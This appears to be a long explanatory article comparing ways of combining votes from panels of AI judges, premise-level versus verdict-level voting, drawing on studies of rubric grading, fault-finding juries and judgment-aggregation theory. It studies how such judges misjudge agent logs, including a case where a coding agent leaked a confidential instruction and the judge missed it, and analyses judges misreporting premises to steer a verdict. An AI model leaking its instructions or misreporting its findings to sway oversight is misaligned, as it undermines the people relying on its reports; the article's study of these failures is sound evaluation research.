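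The researchers used 2,000 photos or comments for each code, and 20 online workers judged each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers then applied the rule to their answers. In the normative condition, workers read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

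The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63.3% of the meals where people's factual answers differed most. For comments the share was only 3.5%, which chance alone could produce at the 5% significance level used for each item, so the evidence for comments comes from the average gap rather than from individual comments.

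Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether people who saw the rule answered differently because they knew more about the situation. A skirt might count as short in an office but not at a party. In an added condition, people answered the factual questions knowing their purpose, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The results still differed from those of people who applied the rule. Asking whether an item complied, instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference.

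It also didn't matter whether people gave their verdict before or after they assessed the features. Order may matter more in complicated cases. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an older experiment by Simon and Mahan, in which jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act.

People who applied the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. The researchers suggest that these people gave the item the benefit of the doubt because a mistaken finding of violation, unlike a mistaken description, can harm someone. Another, simpler reason may be that the selected features were meant to justify the verdict, so a person who had just found no violation had little reason to select any.

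Balagopalan and colleagues compared different people, so their results do not show that anyone contradicted themselves. A person who finds no violation and selects no features is consistent. The assumption fails instead because people's answers on the premises depend on whether they are also deciding the case, so there may be no fixed set of answers. If a company gets its answers on p and q from one group of reviewers and its verdicts from another, the results can conflict even though every reviewer is consistent.

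This effect pushes in the opposite direction from the paradox. Under an all-must-pass rule, counting votes on each premise makes a panel of consistent judges more lenient, but asking people only for facts made the outcome stricter. Both effects could occur in a human panel and might partly cancel out.

The gap carried over to machine learning. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, treating the verdicts of people who had applied the rule as correct. Classifiers trained on the factual answers were less accurate and found too many violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On comments, training a small language model on verdicts instead of factual labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using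 a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

The classifiers were too harsh if the aim is to predict what a human moderator would decide, because people's direct verdicts are then the right standard. But if the code defines a violation as the presence of a feature, the lenient people may have misapplied the code. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which order of reasoning is correct. They point out that US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome first, and one of them then writes the reasons.

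### A fixed formula or the judge's overall score

To test an AI judge's consistency directly, a team could ask it for every premise and a verdict on the same case, then count how often the verdict breaks the rule. The available comparisons are less direct. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, using scores from GPT-4o-mini as the reward. For each question, a model used a reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average.

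They turned the rubric into a score in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge marked each criterion pass or fail, and the score was the combined weight of the passed criteria divided by the combined weight of all criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge saw the answer and the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10.

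Implicit aggregation produced the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues write that fixed weighted sums offer more control and are easier to interpret but "can be brittle". They compared the trained models but not the two scores for the same answer, so we can't tell from their result how often the judge's overall score differed from the weighted sum.

One of their sample rubrics shows how a formula can give a high score to an invalid answer. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours, and the rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets the other six criteria earns 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 81%. Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, however, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid. A judge giving an overall score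 can treat the wrong dose as disqualifying, while the formula lets the other criteria make up for it.

The importance of each criterion may matter less in practice than this example suggests. In a separate test, removing the importance labels from the rubrics barely changed the trained model's score on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations. The model scored 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them.

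Judges who give one overall score still benefit from seeing the reasons. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a model scored 23.9% when trained on overall scores from a judge without a rubric, and 35.9% when the judge had the rubric. Rubrics written without reference answers led to only 32.0%, so part of the gain came from those answers. A team that prefers to vote on verdicts can still give each judge the list of premises.

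### One criterion at a time or the whole list

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined whether a judge's answer on a criterion depends on the other criteria in the prompt. Three language models judged 5,003 pairings of a piece of work with a criterion. In one run they saw a single criterion per request, and in another they saw the whole rubric but answered each criterion separately. The models were not asked for an overall verdict in either run, so the comparison is about how stable their reasons are.

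Some answers will change even if nothing in the request does. The experimenters therefore repeated the whole-rubric requests for 106 pieces of work.

| Judge | Answers that differed between the two set-ups | Answers that changed on an identical rerun | Extra changes due to the set-up (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 |

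The last column covers only the work that the experimenters judged again, so it isn't exactly the difference between the other two. For every judge, random variation accounts for more than half of the changes. The rest is probably an upper limit on the set-up's effect, because the two main runs were eight days apart and the providers could have changed the models in between.

The changes mostly cancelled out. Across 27 pairings of a judge and a dataset, accuracy rose in 13, fell in 11 and stayed the same in 3. By the study's main test, only two changes remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both came from showing the whole rubric on a set of essays by language learners, which raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Luna's gain was an average, though, and its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

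The median of the three judges' answers on each criterion was no more accurate than the most accurate single judge on any dataset in either set-up. With whole rubrics, the median was 14.7 points less accurate than the best judge on the essays. But the whole-rubric set-up needed about four-fifths fewer requests and cost 19% to 45% less.

Peng and colleagues found a much larger effect when judges had more to read. They gave six models one to five criteria per request, using a fifth of their benchmark of 2,458 human-labelled items. For research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens (word fragments), adding criteria changed scores by −6.5 to +2.3 points. For records of coding agents at work, which averaged about 49,400 tokens, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with only two criteria per request, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. Every model did worse with four or five criteria than with one.

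The exact size of these losses is uncertain. The full set of coding items includes only 145 violations, so a fifth of it probably has about 30. Because the score gives violations as much weight as passes, one missed violation can move it by about two points. GPT-OSS-120B lost 9.5 points with two criteria, gained 6.6 with three and lost 15.4 with four, which looks partly like chance. But losses of 20 points or more in several models are hard to dismiss as chance.

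The two studies are compatible if the main difficulty is finding the evidence. The texts judged on graded scales in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* were at most 1,114 words long, so a judge could easily check several criteria in one reading. In a coding record, the evidence for each criterion may be spread over dozens of tool calls. An agent's log is more like a coding record, so a team whose judges check p and q in one request should first test whether separate requests give better answers.

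### Noise

The simplest explanation for a mismatch is noise. Suppose a judge understands the policy perfectly, accepts both premises and approves, but has a 10% chance of answering each of the three questions wrongly. The recorded verdict will then break the policy in 25% of cases.

Overall scores are noisy too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores for each response from 12 judge models, changing only the random seed. The scores fluctuated and clustered near the top of the scale, so even a small fluctuation could change which of two responses scored higher.

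Each added criterion gives judges another chance to make a mistake, and this affects the two methods differently. Consider a good action that must meet five criteria, assessed by three judges who each have a 10% chance of error on any answer. If the panel votes on each criterion, it approves the action 87% of the time. If each judge derives a verdict from their own five answers and the panel votes on those verdicts, it approves the action only 63% of the time. If the judges instead answer a single verdict question directly, with the same error rate, the panel approves it 97% of the time. In this example, voting on reasons is more accurate than voting on verdicts only if judges derive their verdicts from the checklist, or if they are much less reliable when they answer directly.

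A team can reduce noise by asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer. Peng and colleagues got most of the benefit within three to five votes. But if a judge is usually wrong on a criterion, more votes make the majority answer more likely to be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the wrong answer on 19.8% of the coding criteria, and its accuracy on those fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five.

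### A reason missing from the rule

A judge may also accept every premise and still vote to block for a good reason that the rule omits. In the table at the start of this section, Judges B and C might have noticed that a court has ordered the company to keep the customer records. A vote on verdicts would then block the deletion, but a vote on premises would let it run because no premise covers the court order.

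The company can fix this by adding a third premise, that no legal order protects the records. Judges B and C would reject it, so both methods would block. The people who applied the rules in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment may also have been weighing how sure they should be before finding someone at fault, which the codes left out.

However, judges also add requirements they shouldn't. Peng and colleagues inspected errors by leading models and found that some judges had demanded specific wording or extra reasoning that the criterion didn't mention. In another case, a criterion required the agent to write in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. A vote on verdicts allows both sensible additions and mistaken ones.

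Asking judges to name any further reason for blocking helps to separate these cases from random errors. A judge who erred at random will probably answer differently on a rerun, while one who knows about the court order should give the same reason again. The team then has to decide whether its policy is a complete list of tests or only a guide. If it is complete, a judge who adds a test is making an error, and voting on the premises correctly excludes that test.

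### A halo effect

In a halo effect, a judge forms an overall impression first, and that impression influences its answer on each premise. Peng and colleagues give an example based on a real case. A user asked a coding agent for a secret key. The agent refused, but in doing so revealed a confidential instruction. When asked whether the agent had avoided repeating its instructions, the judge answered yes because the agent had refused to reveal the key, although that was a separate matter.

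Good writers tend to do well on most traits, so some of the correlation between trait scores is real rather than a halo. To measure the halo, *LLM Judges as Raters* used the correlations that remained after a statistical model had accounted for each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity. The AI judges averaged 0.26, which indicates much more halo than trained human raters showed on one set of essays (0.00 to 0.07) and about as much as human raters showed on another.

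Noise and missing reasons create visible mismatches, but a halo tends to hide them. In the original example, Judge C rejected p but accepted q. Suppose the missing authorisation makes the whole request look suspicious, so Judge C rejects q too. Then q fails 2–1, and the two methods no longer conflict because both block the request. But the panel has now recorded that nobody can undo the deletion, which Judge C would not have said if asked about the backup alone.

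If each judge answers yes to everything or no to everything (a complete halo), voting on verdicts and voting on reasons give the same result, but the reasons add no information. A perfect match between a judge's verdict and reasons is therefore weak evidence that the judge reasoned from one to the other.

Putting each criterion in a separate prompt, without asking for a verdict, removes the influence of the other answers. It doesn't fully remove the halo effect, because the judge still reads the whole log and may form an overall impression from it. For the database, a stronger safeguard is to give the judge of q only the backup records, so that a suspicious-looking request can't affect the answer.

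## What happened when AI panels pooled findings instead of verdicts?

In the database example, every judge answers the same two questions. Developers often ask AI judges to list whatever is wrong instead. That makes votes harder to count, because two judges can object to different faults.

### Jurors who list faults freely

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a panel of this kind that they built at Amazon to find mistakes in long chains of reasoning. Each juror reads a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps. In the first phase, each juror works alone and returns a list of faults, with step numbers, a description, a severity rating and quotations as evidence. Their instructions are to leave out vague criticisms and to mark any later step that rests on an earlier mistake.

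The second phase combines the jurors' lists of faults into one through deliberation or consolidation. In deliberation, a moderator model chooses who speaks next and asks jurors to defend or concede their points, without seeing the problem or the solution. The final list contains the faults that a majority endorsed and those that one juror raised and nobody contested. In consolidation, a single model repeats the whole check with access to the jurors' lists. Its prompt includes the warning "Head-count is not evidence", so it can reject a fault that every juror listed.

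The main test used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Human annotators had marked each step right or wrong, and about four in ten were wrong. Wang and colleagues also applied two simple counting rules to the first-phase lists. One rule flags a step if more than half the jurors listed it, and the other flags it if any juror did. The balanced score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps that the panel flags and the share of sound steps that it leaves alone.

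| Panel | Faulty steps found: majority | Any juror | Deliberation | Balanced score: majority | Any juror | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading models | 63% | 88% | 87% | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 56% | 83% | 78% | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 43% | 75% | 75% | 59.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open models | 38% | 79% | 77% | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
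| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b | 52% | 74% | 79% | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Three runs of Qwen3.6-27B | 38% | 63% | 60% | 54.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 |

Majority voting missed between 37% and 62% of the faulty steps but had the fewest false alarms. With the five smaller models, it flagged about 2% of the sound steps, compared with about 20% when a single juror's finding was enough to flag a step.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains the low figures. Working alone, the five smaller models each found between 35% and 50% of the faulty steps, and if each model usually misses a fault, a majority will usually miss it too. If the five had searched independently, about 33% of the faulty steps would have appeared on a majority of their lists, and 93% on at least one. The actual figures were 38% and 79%, which are closer together because the models tended to find the same faults.

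The pattern was similar on DeltaBench, a larger set of reasoning traces that also covers coding and science. On that benchmark's own scale, a majority vote among three runs of gpt-oss-120b scored 38.7, slightly below the best single run's 39.7. Keeping every juror's findings scored 48.2, and deliberation scored 47.9.

Pooling helped even when all the jurors were copies of one model. Individual runs of gpt-oss-120b scored 67 to 69 on Hard2Verify, and three runs pooled together scored 80 without any discussion. Finding a fault in a long proof is partly luck, so a second run finds faults that the first one missed. A panel with a low effective number of votes can therefore still be good at finding faults.

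Deliberation beat the any-juror count on four of the six panels and lost on two. The largest gap was 2.9 points, and each panel's deliberation score is uncertain by roughly 3 points, so it is unclear which method is better. Most of the improvement over a single juror came from keeping every juror's findings. A panel improved little on a very strong judge. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, half a point below the five-model panel that included it.

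Consolidation was cheaper than deliberation but scored 0.4 to 1.5 points lower on the four mixed panels. It also leaves the final decision to one model. Replacing that model shifted the two open-model panels' scores by more than 6 points, while replacing the deliberation moderator shifted them by 2.6 to 3.7 points.

### Silence is not a "no"

A juror who doesn't list step 14 as faulty may have found it sound, overlooked it, dropped the criticism as too vague, or blamed the same mistake on step 13. A majority count treats all of these as votes that step 14 is sound. In deliberation, silence can have the opposite effect, because a fault that nobody contests stays on the list.

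The same thing could happen with the database. Suppose the software asks the three judges to list their objections to the deletion. Judge A has none. Judge B writes that nobody can undo the change, but doesn't mention that the authorisation looks doubtful too. Judge C writes only that the user never authorised it. Each objection has one supporter out of three, so neither has a majority and the deletion runs. If the software had asked all three judges about p, Judges B and C would both have answered no, and the panel would have blocked the change.

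Premise-level voting therefore needs a fixed list of questions and an answer from every judge to every question. Numbering the steps wasn't enough, because the jurors could skip them. The original Hard2Verify prompt requires a right-or-wrong answer on each step. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with that prompt and 83.9 with the fault-listing one, so answering every question didn't lower the single judge's score. Wang and colleagues used only the fault-listing prompt for their panels, so their results aren't evidence against voting on a fixed list.

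Open lists can catch a problem nobody thought to ask about, such as the court order that protected the customer records. A team can get both benefits in two rounds. The judges first list objections freely, and the software then puts each objection to every judge as a yes/no question. This takes another round of requests, but the team no longer has to count a judge's silence as an answer.

### Turning a list into a verdict

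A panel still needs a rule for turning its findings into a decision, and "reject if anything is wrong" is harsh when judges can object to anything. Wang and colleagues ran a four-model jury on 1,920 solutions to competition problems, all written by one model. The jury found at least one fault rated above "neutral" in 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong final answer, and in 505 of the 1,536 with a right one. Rejecting every solution with such a fault would have thrown out almost a third of the solutions with a right answer, though some of those probably did contain a mistake that didn't affect the answer.

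Detailed findings were more useful as feedback than the locations of the faults alone. Wang and colleagues asked the model to try again on all 877 solutions with a fault. When they told it only which steps were faulty, it got 71.2% right. When they also gave it the jury's description and severity rating of each fault, it got 76.2% right, correcting more wrong answers and changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. A vote to reject would have given the model neither the location nor the description of a fault.

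Combining findings with a fixed rule was less accurate than voting on verdicts in one test from *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026). Judges decided whether the evidence for a claim supported it, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. In one set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 split each claim into smaller claims of its own choosing and labelled each one, and a rule combined the labels. The rule returned "supports", for example, only if the evidence supported every part that mattered and refuted none. On 100 claims whose evidence pointed clearly one way, the rule was right 39% of the time, while a panel of three models that voted on the overall answer was right 78% of the time.

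This is close to a comparison of reasons and verdicts, but it isn't a fair one, because one model supplied the reasons and three supplied the verdicts. The single model also chose its own list of parts. Xu attributes the result to the rule, which provided no way to weigh a side issue against the main question, so a doubtful detail could overturn an obvious answer.

Rules do better when somebody has written the criteria in advance. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model splits the trial's published requirements into separate conditions and looks for each one in the patient's record. A logic solver, which is ordinary software, then combines the findings using the trial's own "and" and "or" rules. On 363 pairs of patients and trials with official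 human judgments, VERDICT's F1 score was 0.04 to 0.10 higher than that of the best system that asked the same model for an overall answer. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed patients and wrongly accepted ones.

The solver doesn't explain the whole gain. With GPT-5-mini, a rival system that also used a solver scored 0.70, below both the best direct answers at 0.78 and VERDICT at 0.83. The two solver systems differ in how they get the answers that go into the rule, and applying the rule can't correct a wrong answer about a premise.

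Missing information causes problems here too. VERDICT with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human judgments on 59 pairs, and 31 of those disagreements came from facts that the patient's record didn't mention. A written policy can specify what VERDICT should assume in such cases. Where no policy applies, the solver assumes whatever would make the patient eligible and lists the assumption for a clinician to check. That default is sensible for suggesting trials, but an irreversible deletion should have the opposite one, so that a log with no mention of a backup counts as a "no" on q.

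### Three votes on every criterion

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can handle American healthcare administration, such as getting an insurer to approve a scan. It has 75 tasks, and 30 combinations of model and software attempted each one three times. To grade an attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 votes three times on each item in a fixed list of pass/fail criteria, and the majority decides. One criterion might be whether the agent based its reasoning on the right section of the insurer's policy.

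Ordinary software, rather than the judge, checks whatever it can read directly from the simulated hospital and insurance systems, such as whether the case ended in the correct status, whether the agent produced the required letters, and whether it changed any other patient's records. An attempt must pass both the software's checks and the judge's, so excellent reasoning can't make up for a missing letter. A separate scorecard gives partial credit, but only to help diagnose failures.

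The software and the judge both appear to be needed. Across 5,012 attempts that received both results, they agreed 65.6% of the time. The judge failed 90.3% of the attempts that the software failed. Given both figures, the software must have passed at least 1,200 attempts that the judge failed. The database panel could likewise check q with a direct query and leave p to the judges.

If every criterion in the judge's part must also pass, this is premise-level voting on an all-must-pass checklist, which is more lenient than voting on verdicts. The leniency would have mattered little here, because the three votes on a criterion were unanimous about 93% of the time. Suppose a task has seven criteria and the votes on each one split independently 5% of the time. If we group the votes into three imaginary judges, the two methods could conflict on at most about 3% of attempts. The judges have to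 be imaginary because each vote covers a single criterion, so no voter assesses the whole attempt.

Three votes from one model can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, so Chen, Metelski and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.2, grade three of the agent set-ups again. It agreed with Claude on 89.2% of the criterion decisions, but with GLM-5.2 grading, the pass rate of the agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. The GPT-5.5 agent's rate stayed at 20.9%, and the GLM-5.1 agent's fell from 18.7% to 16.4%. Claude may have graded the agent running on a Claude model too generously, though three set-ups are too few to be sure. A healthcare worker who graded nine attempts agreed with Claude on 66 of 69 criterion decisions.

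### Outvoting the judge who sees both sides

When one possible verdict is that the evidence conflicts, a panel voting on verdicts can also mistakenly choose one side with high confidence. Xu gave a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini 150 claims that the benchmark labels as having conflicting evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

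The panel picked a side in this way on 28 of the 150 claims, or 18.7%. Four newer models working alone did so on 21.3% to 48.0%, but none of them was on the panel, so the difference doesn't show that panels help. Xu made a fairer comparison in a version without the "conflicting" option. Haiku alone picked a side on 84.0% of these claims and the panel on 88.7%, but on a second dataset the two rates were the same.

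All three votes were available for 27 of the panel's 28 errors. In 14 of them the judges were unanimous, so no way of counting the votes would have helped. In the other 13, one judge declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it.

Xu tried a rule that answers "conflicting" whenever any judge does. The panel's errors on the 150 claims fell from 28 to 15, but its accuracy on the one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%. One-sided claims are far more common in practice. The benchmark's development set contains 427 of them and 38 conflicting ones. At the same rates, the rule would correct about 3 answers in that set and make about 47 correct answers wrong. The rule would be worth using only if wrongly picking a side were at least 14 times as bad as wrongly reporting a conflict.

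The dissenting judge would also have been outvoted if the panel had voted on reasons. Each of the four possible answers corresponds to accepting or rejecting two premises, that some of the evidence supports the claim and that some of it refutes the claim. A judge who answers "conflicting" accepts both. If the other two judges answer "refutes", they reject the first premise and accept the second, so they have the majority on each. Two judges who agree on every premise will always outvote the third, who could change the result only under a different voting threshold.

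Asking about the premises can still help if it changes what the judges answer. Xu later asked single judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where its verdict had picked a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. Both could often find the conflict when asked, so their verdicts did not reliably reflect the conflicts they could identify.

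Asking directly also introduced errors. GPT-5.6 Terra had correctly answered "conflicting" on 92 claims, but when asked directly, it failed to recognise the conflict on about 19 of them. The net gain was about 10 claims out of 150. Two other models were even less consistent, recognising only a little over half of the conflicts they had reported.

The wording of the instructions mattered more than the method of counting. Xu's prompt included arguments for the "conflicting" answer and three worked examples of it. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four answers, the four newer models picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The labels are also unreliable. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims using the same instructions. One judged three to be truly conflicting and the other judged two, with no claims in common.

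*Accountable AI* tests in another way whether a stated reason is behind a verdict. When a system that answers directly had rejected a patient, the experimenters edited the patient's record to remove the obstacles the system had named, then asked again. The systems changed their decision in only 27% to 65% of cases. A clinician judged about 80% of the edits in a sample to be valid, so faulty edits account for part of the shortfall. A team could run the same check on a judge that blocks a database deletion for lack of a backup. If the judge still blocks the deletion after the team edits the case file to include a working backup, something other than the stated reason is behind the verdict.

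### What a direct comparison would need

None of these four studies applied both methods to the same panel's answers. The clinical-trial work came close, because a panel of five GPT-5 judges labelled 552 patient-trial pairs as eligible or ineligible, and a clinician checked a sample. These labels served as the correct answers for testing VERDICT, but they record only the panel's verdicts. If most judges accepted each condition while most rejected the patient, the label would be "ineligible", and the benchmark would count VERDICT as wrong for following the conditions. The labels don't show how often that happened.

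A proper test would need the following data:

- a decision rule and a fixed list of premises, both written before the judges see any cases
- each judge's answer to every premise, with "can't tell" as a separate option
- each judge's overall verdict, from a separate request so that the premise answers don't influence it
- repeated runs on some of the cases, to measure random variation
- trusted answers for the cases where the methods conflict

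The experimenters could then compare the vote on premises with the vote on stated verdicts. They could also work out the verdict implied by each judge's premise answers, to tell a true doctrinal paradox from a judge whose stated verdict didn't follow from its own answers.

The two methods rarely conflict, so an experiment comparing them has to be large. With three independent judges who are 80% accurate, and half of all requests passing each test, the methods conflict on 3.8% of requests, and premise voting is right in 64% of those conflicts. An experiment needs about 100 conflicts, or about 2,600 requests, to have a good chance of distinguishing 64% from an even split. If the judges' errors overlap as much as those of the nine models on MNLI, it needs about 4,300 requests. At these rates, the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify would yield only a handful of conflicts, although longer checklists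 would make conflicts more frequent.

AI panels can produce these data much faster than courts can. If three judges each rule on two premises and a verdict for 2,600 requests, they give 23,400 short answers. Human labelling is the expensive part, but to compare the methods, a person needs to investigate only the hundred or so requests on which they differ, because when the methods agree, they are either both right or both wrong.

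## Can a judge gain by misreporting a reason?

So far every judge has answered honestly, even when mistaken, but premise-level voting can give a judge an incentive to lie. In the running example, Judge B thinks that the user authorised the deletion but that nobody can undo it, so B wants the panel to block it. If B votes honestly, the panel accepts both premises 2–1 and lets the deletion run. B can stop it by falsely denying p, the premise that the user authorised it.

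| | p: did the user authorise it? | q: is it possible to undo it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | |
| Judge B | no (B believes yes) | no | |
| Judge C | no | yes | |
| Panel | no (2–1) | yes (2–1) | block |

B gets the verdict B thinks is right, but the panel records that the user never authorised the deletion, which two of its three members don't believe. Judge C could get the same verdict by falsely denying q. If the panel votes on verdicts instead, neither judge gains by lying, because both vote to block and the panel blocks.

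With an all-must-pass rule, only judges who want to block can gain this way, because a judge who honestly approves has already said yes to everything. Lies of this kind therefore make the panel stricter under that rule, but more lenient under a disjunctive one. In the Supreme Court's *Tidewater* case, for example, a vote on each ground would have gone against the insurance company. The two justices who accepted only the first ground could have reversed that result by claiming to accept the second as well, which would then have passed 5–4.

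### Opportunity and incentive

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. A judge has an opportunity if the panel's answer to some question differs from the judge's own, and the judge could make the two match by submitting different answers. Whether an opportunity exists depends only on the voting rule, but the incentive to use it also depends on what the judge wants.

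They proved that a rule open to every combination of consistent answers gives nobody such an opportunity exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The panel's answer to each question depends only on the judges' answers to that question (independence).
- If one more judge accepts a claim, the panel never drops that claim as a result (monotonicity).

If both conditions hold, lying about one question can't affect the panel's answer to another, and lying about the question itself can only push the panel away from the judge's own answer. Independence is necessary because without it, two sets of ballots can lead to different panel answers to a question even though each judge answers it the same way in both. If we turn one set into the other by replacing one judge's ballot at a time, the panel's answer flips at some step. The judge whose ballot changed at that step disagrees with one of the two results,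 and can get the result they agree with by submitting the other ballot. B's lie is such a step, since both of B's ballots imply "block" but the panel's verdict changes.

Verdict voting meets both conditions. Premise voting meets them for the premises p and q, so no judge can bring the panel's answer on either premise closer to their own by lying. However, it fails independence for the verdict.

Verdict voting avoids manipulation by leaving the premises undecided. A panel that must decide every question faces another impossibility theorem, similar to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections with three or more candidates. Suppose the panel votes on the decision rule itself as well as on p, q and the verdict. If its answers must always be complete and consistent, and votes can change its answer on every claim that could be either true or false, then dictatorship is the only voting method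 that never gives a judge an opportunity to manipulate.

If the company's policy is fixed instead, the rule that the panel answers yes only when all judges do meets both conditions, so it is safe from manipulation even though any judge can veto a yes. Requiring a large enough majority for every claim is also safe if the panel may leave some questions open.

### What the judges want

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no judge can gain by misreporting, so whether a rule is strategy-proof depends on what counts as a gain. A judge can believe something without wanting the panel to accept it. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions warm the planet but would pay higher taxes if the group agreed. This owner would lie under verdict voting too. Verdict voting is strategy-proof only for judges who want the panel to share their view of the case.

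Even judges without such a stake can want different things. *Reason-oriented* judges care only that the panel's answers on the premises match their own, perhaps because the panel's findings will serve as precedents. Premise voting is strategy-proof for them, since lying about p could only move the panel away from what they believe about p. It is not strategy-proof for *outcome-oriented* judges, who care only about the verdict.

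If all the judges are outcome-oriented, the two methods lead to the same verdict. A judge who wants to block never does worse by denying both premises, however the others vote, and a judge who wants to approve never does worse by accepting both. If all three judges in the example vote this way, the result is as follows.

| | p | q | Verdict the judge wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | approve |
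| Judge B | no | no | block |
| Judge C | no | no | block |
| Panel | no (2–1) | no (2–1) | block (2–1) |

Each premise column now matches the verdict column, so voting on premises gives the same result as voting on verdicts. This happens with any number of judges and any checklist that requires either every premise or at least one premise to pass. The ballots form an equilibrium, meaning that no judge can do better by changing only their own answers. There are other equilibria, such as all three judges accepting both premises, where no single judge could change the result. But B and C would then be choosing ballots that are sometimes worse for them, and never better, than another ballot they could cast.

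Misreporting also removes premise voting's advantage in accuracy, and not every judge has to do it. Suppose three independent judges are each right about each premise 80% of the time, but some of them answer every premise to match the verdict they favour.

| Judges who misreport | Good actions approved | Actions failing one test approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 9.3% |
| One | 73.7% | 7.7% |
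| Two or three | 70.5% | 6.9% |

The last row shows the figures for verdict voting. With two strategic judges, the panel is already equivalent to a verdict vote, because if they disagree, the honest judge decides, and the panel approves only if both of that judge's answers are yes. The team also loses the record it could have used to see which premise its judges tend to get wrong.

### Scores can be exaggerated

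Dietrich and List extended the analysis to numerical estimates in 2026. A judge can manipulate an estimate if misreporting something would move the panel's figure toward the judge's own. Averages are easy to manipulate. In the earlier risk example, the judges' scores of $9,500, $7,500 and $6,000 average about $7,670, which is above the company's $7,000 limit. If Judge C reports $3,000 instead of $6,000, the average falls to about $6,670 and the change runs. The median would stay at $7,500 however low a score Judge C reported.

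Using medians no longer prevents a judge from gaining by misreporting once a formula combines several of them. In the same example, the median probability (20%) times the median loss ($30,000) is $6,000, so the change runs. Judge A, whose own figures are 10% and $95,000, wants to block it. If A reports a probability of 40% instead of 10%, the median probability rises to 30% and the score to $9,000, close to the $9,500 that A's honest figures give.

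By Theorem 2 of the 2026 paper, a rule that nobody can manipulate must settle each quantity separately and give the same result if a judge switches to the panel's own estimates. These two conditions looked easiest to give up when the only concern was keeping a panel consistent. Theorem 3 combines this with the earlier impossibility result. If three or more quantities constrain one another, as probability, loss and expected loss do, no rule that is safe from manipulation can do all four of these things: accept every combination of consistent estimates, always give consistent results, count judges equally, and treat two competing sets of estimates alike.

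Dietrich and List add that judges might not use their opportunities to misreport, depending on how much they know about the others' estimates and whether they care about telling the truth. Not knowing the others' estimates is little protection against a judge who wants to block a database change, since that judge can safely deny every premise without knowing how the others will vote.

### When judges all want the right verdict

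B's lie makes sense only if B is confident of being right. A judge who wants the panel to reach the correct verdict, whatever it is, should also consider what the other judges may have noticed, so voting honestly can be a mistake even when the panel votes on verdicts.

Suppose each premise holds for 80% of requests, independently, the judges are again 80% accurate, and both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad. A judge who finds an authorisation but no working backup should put the chance that the request is good at 47%, and so would block it. But in a panel of three, this judge's vote matters only when the other two are split. If they vote honestly, a split means one of them found both premises true, which raises the chance that the request is good to 61%. The judge would therefore help the panel by voting to approve.

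De Clippel and Eliaz (2015), in *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation*, compared premise voting with verdict voting for judges who share a decision rule and agree on how bad each error is, but have independent and imperfect information about the premises. They proved that for any equilibrium of verdict voting in which all judges follow the same strategy, premise voting has an equilibrium that gives the same verdicts. The judges only have to agree on one set of premise answers that means "approve" and another that means "block". Premise voting can therefore do at least as well as verdict voting with any decision rule and any majority threshold short of unanimity.

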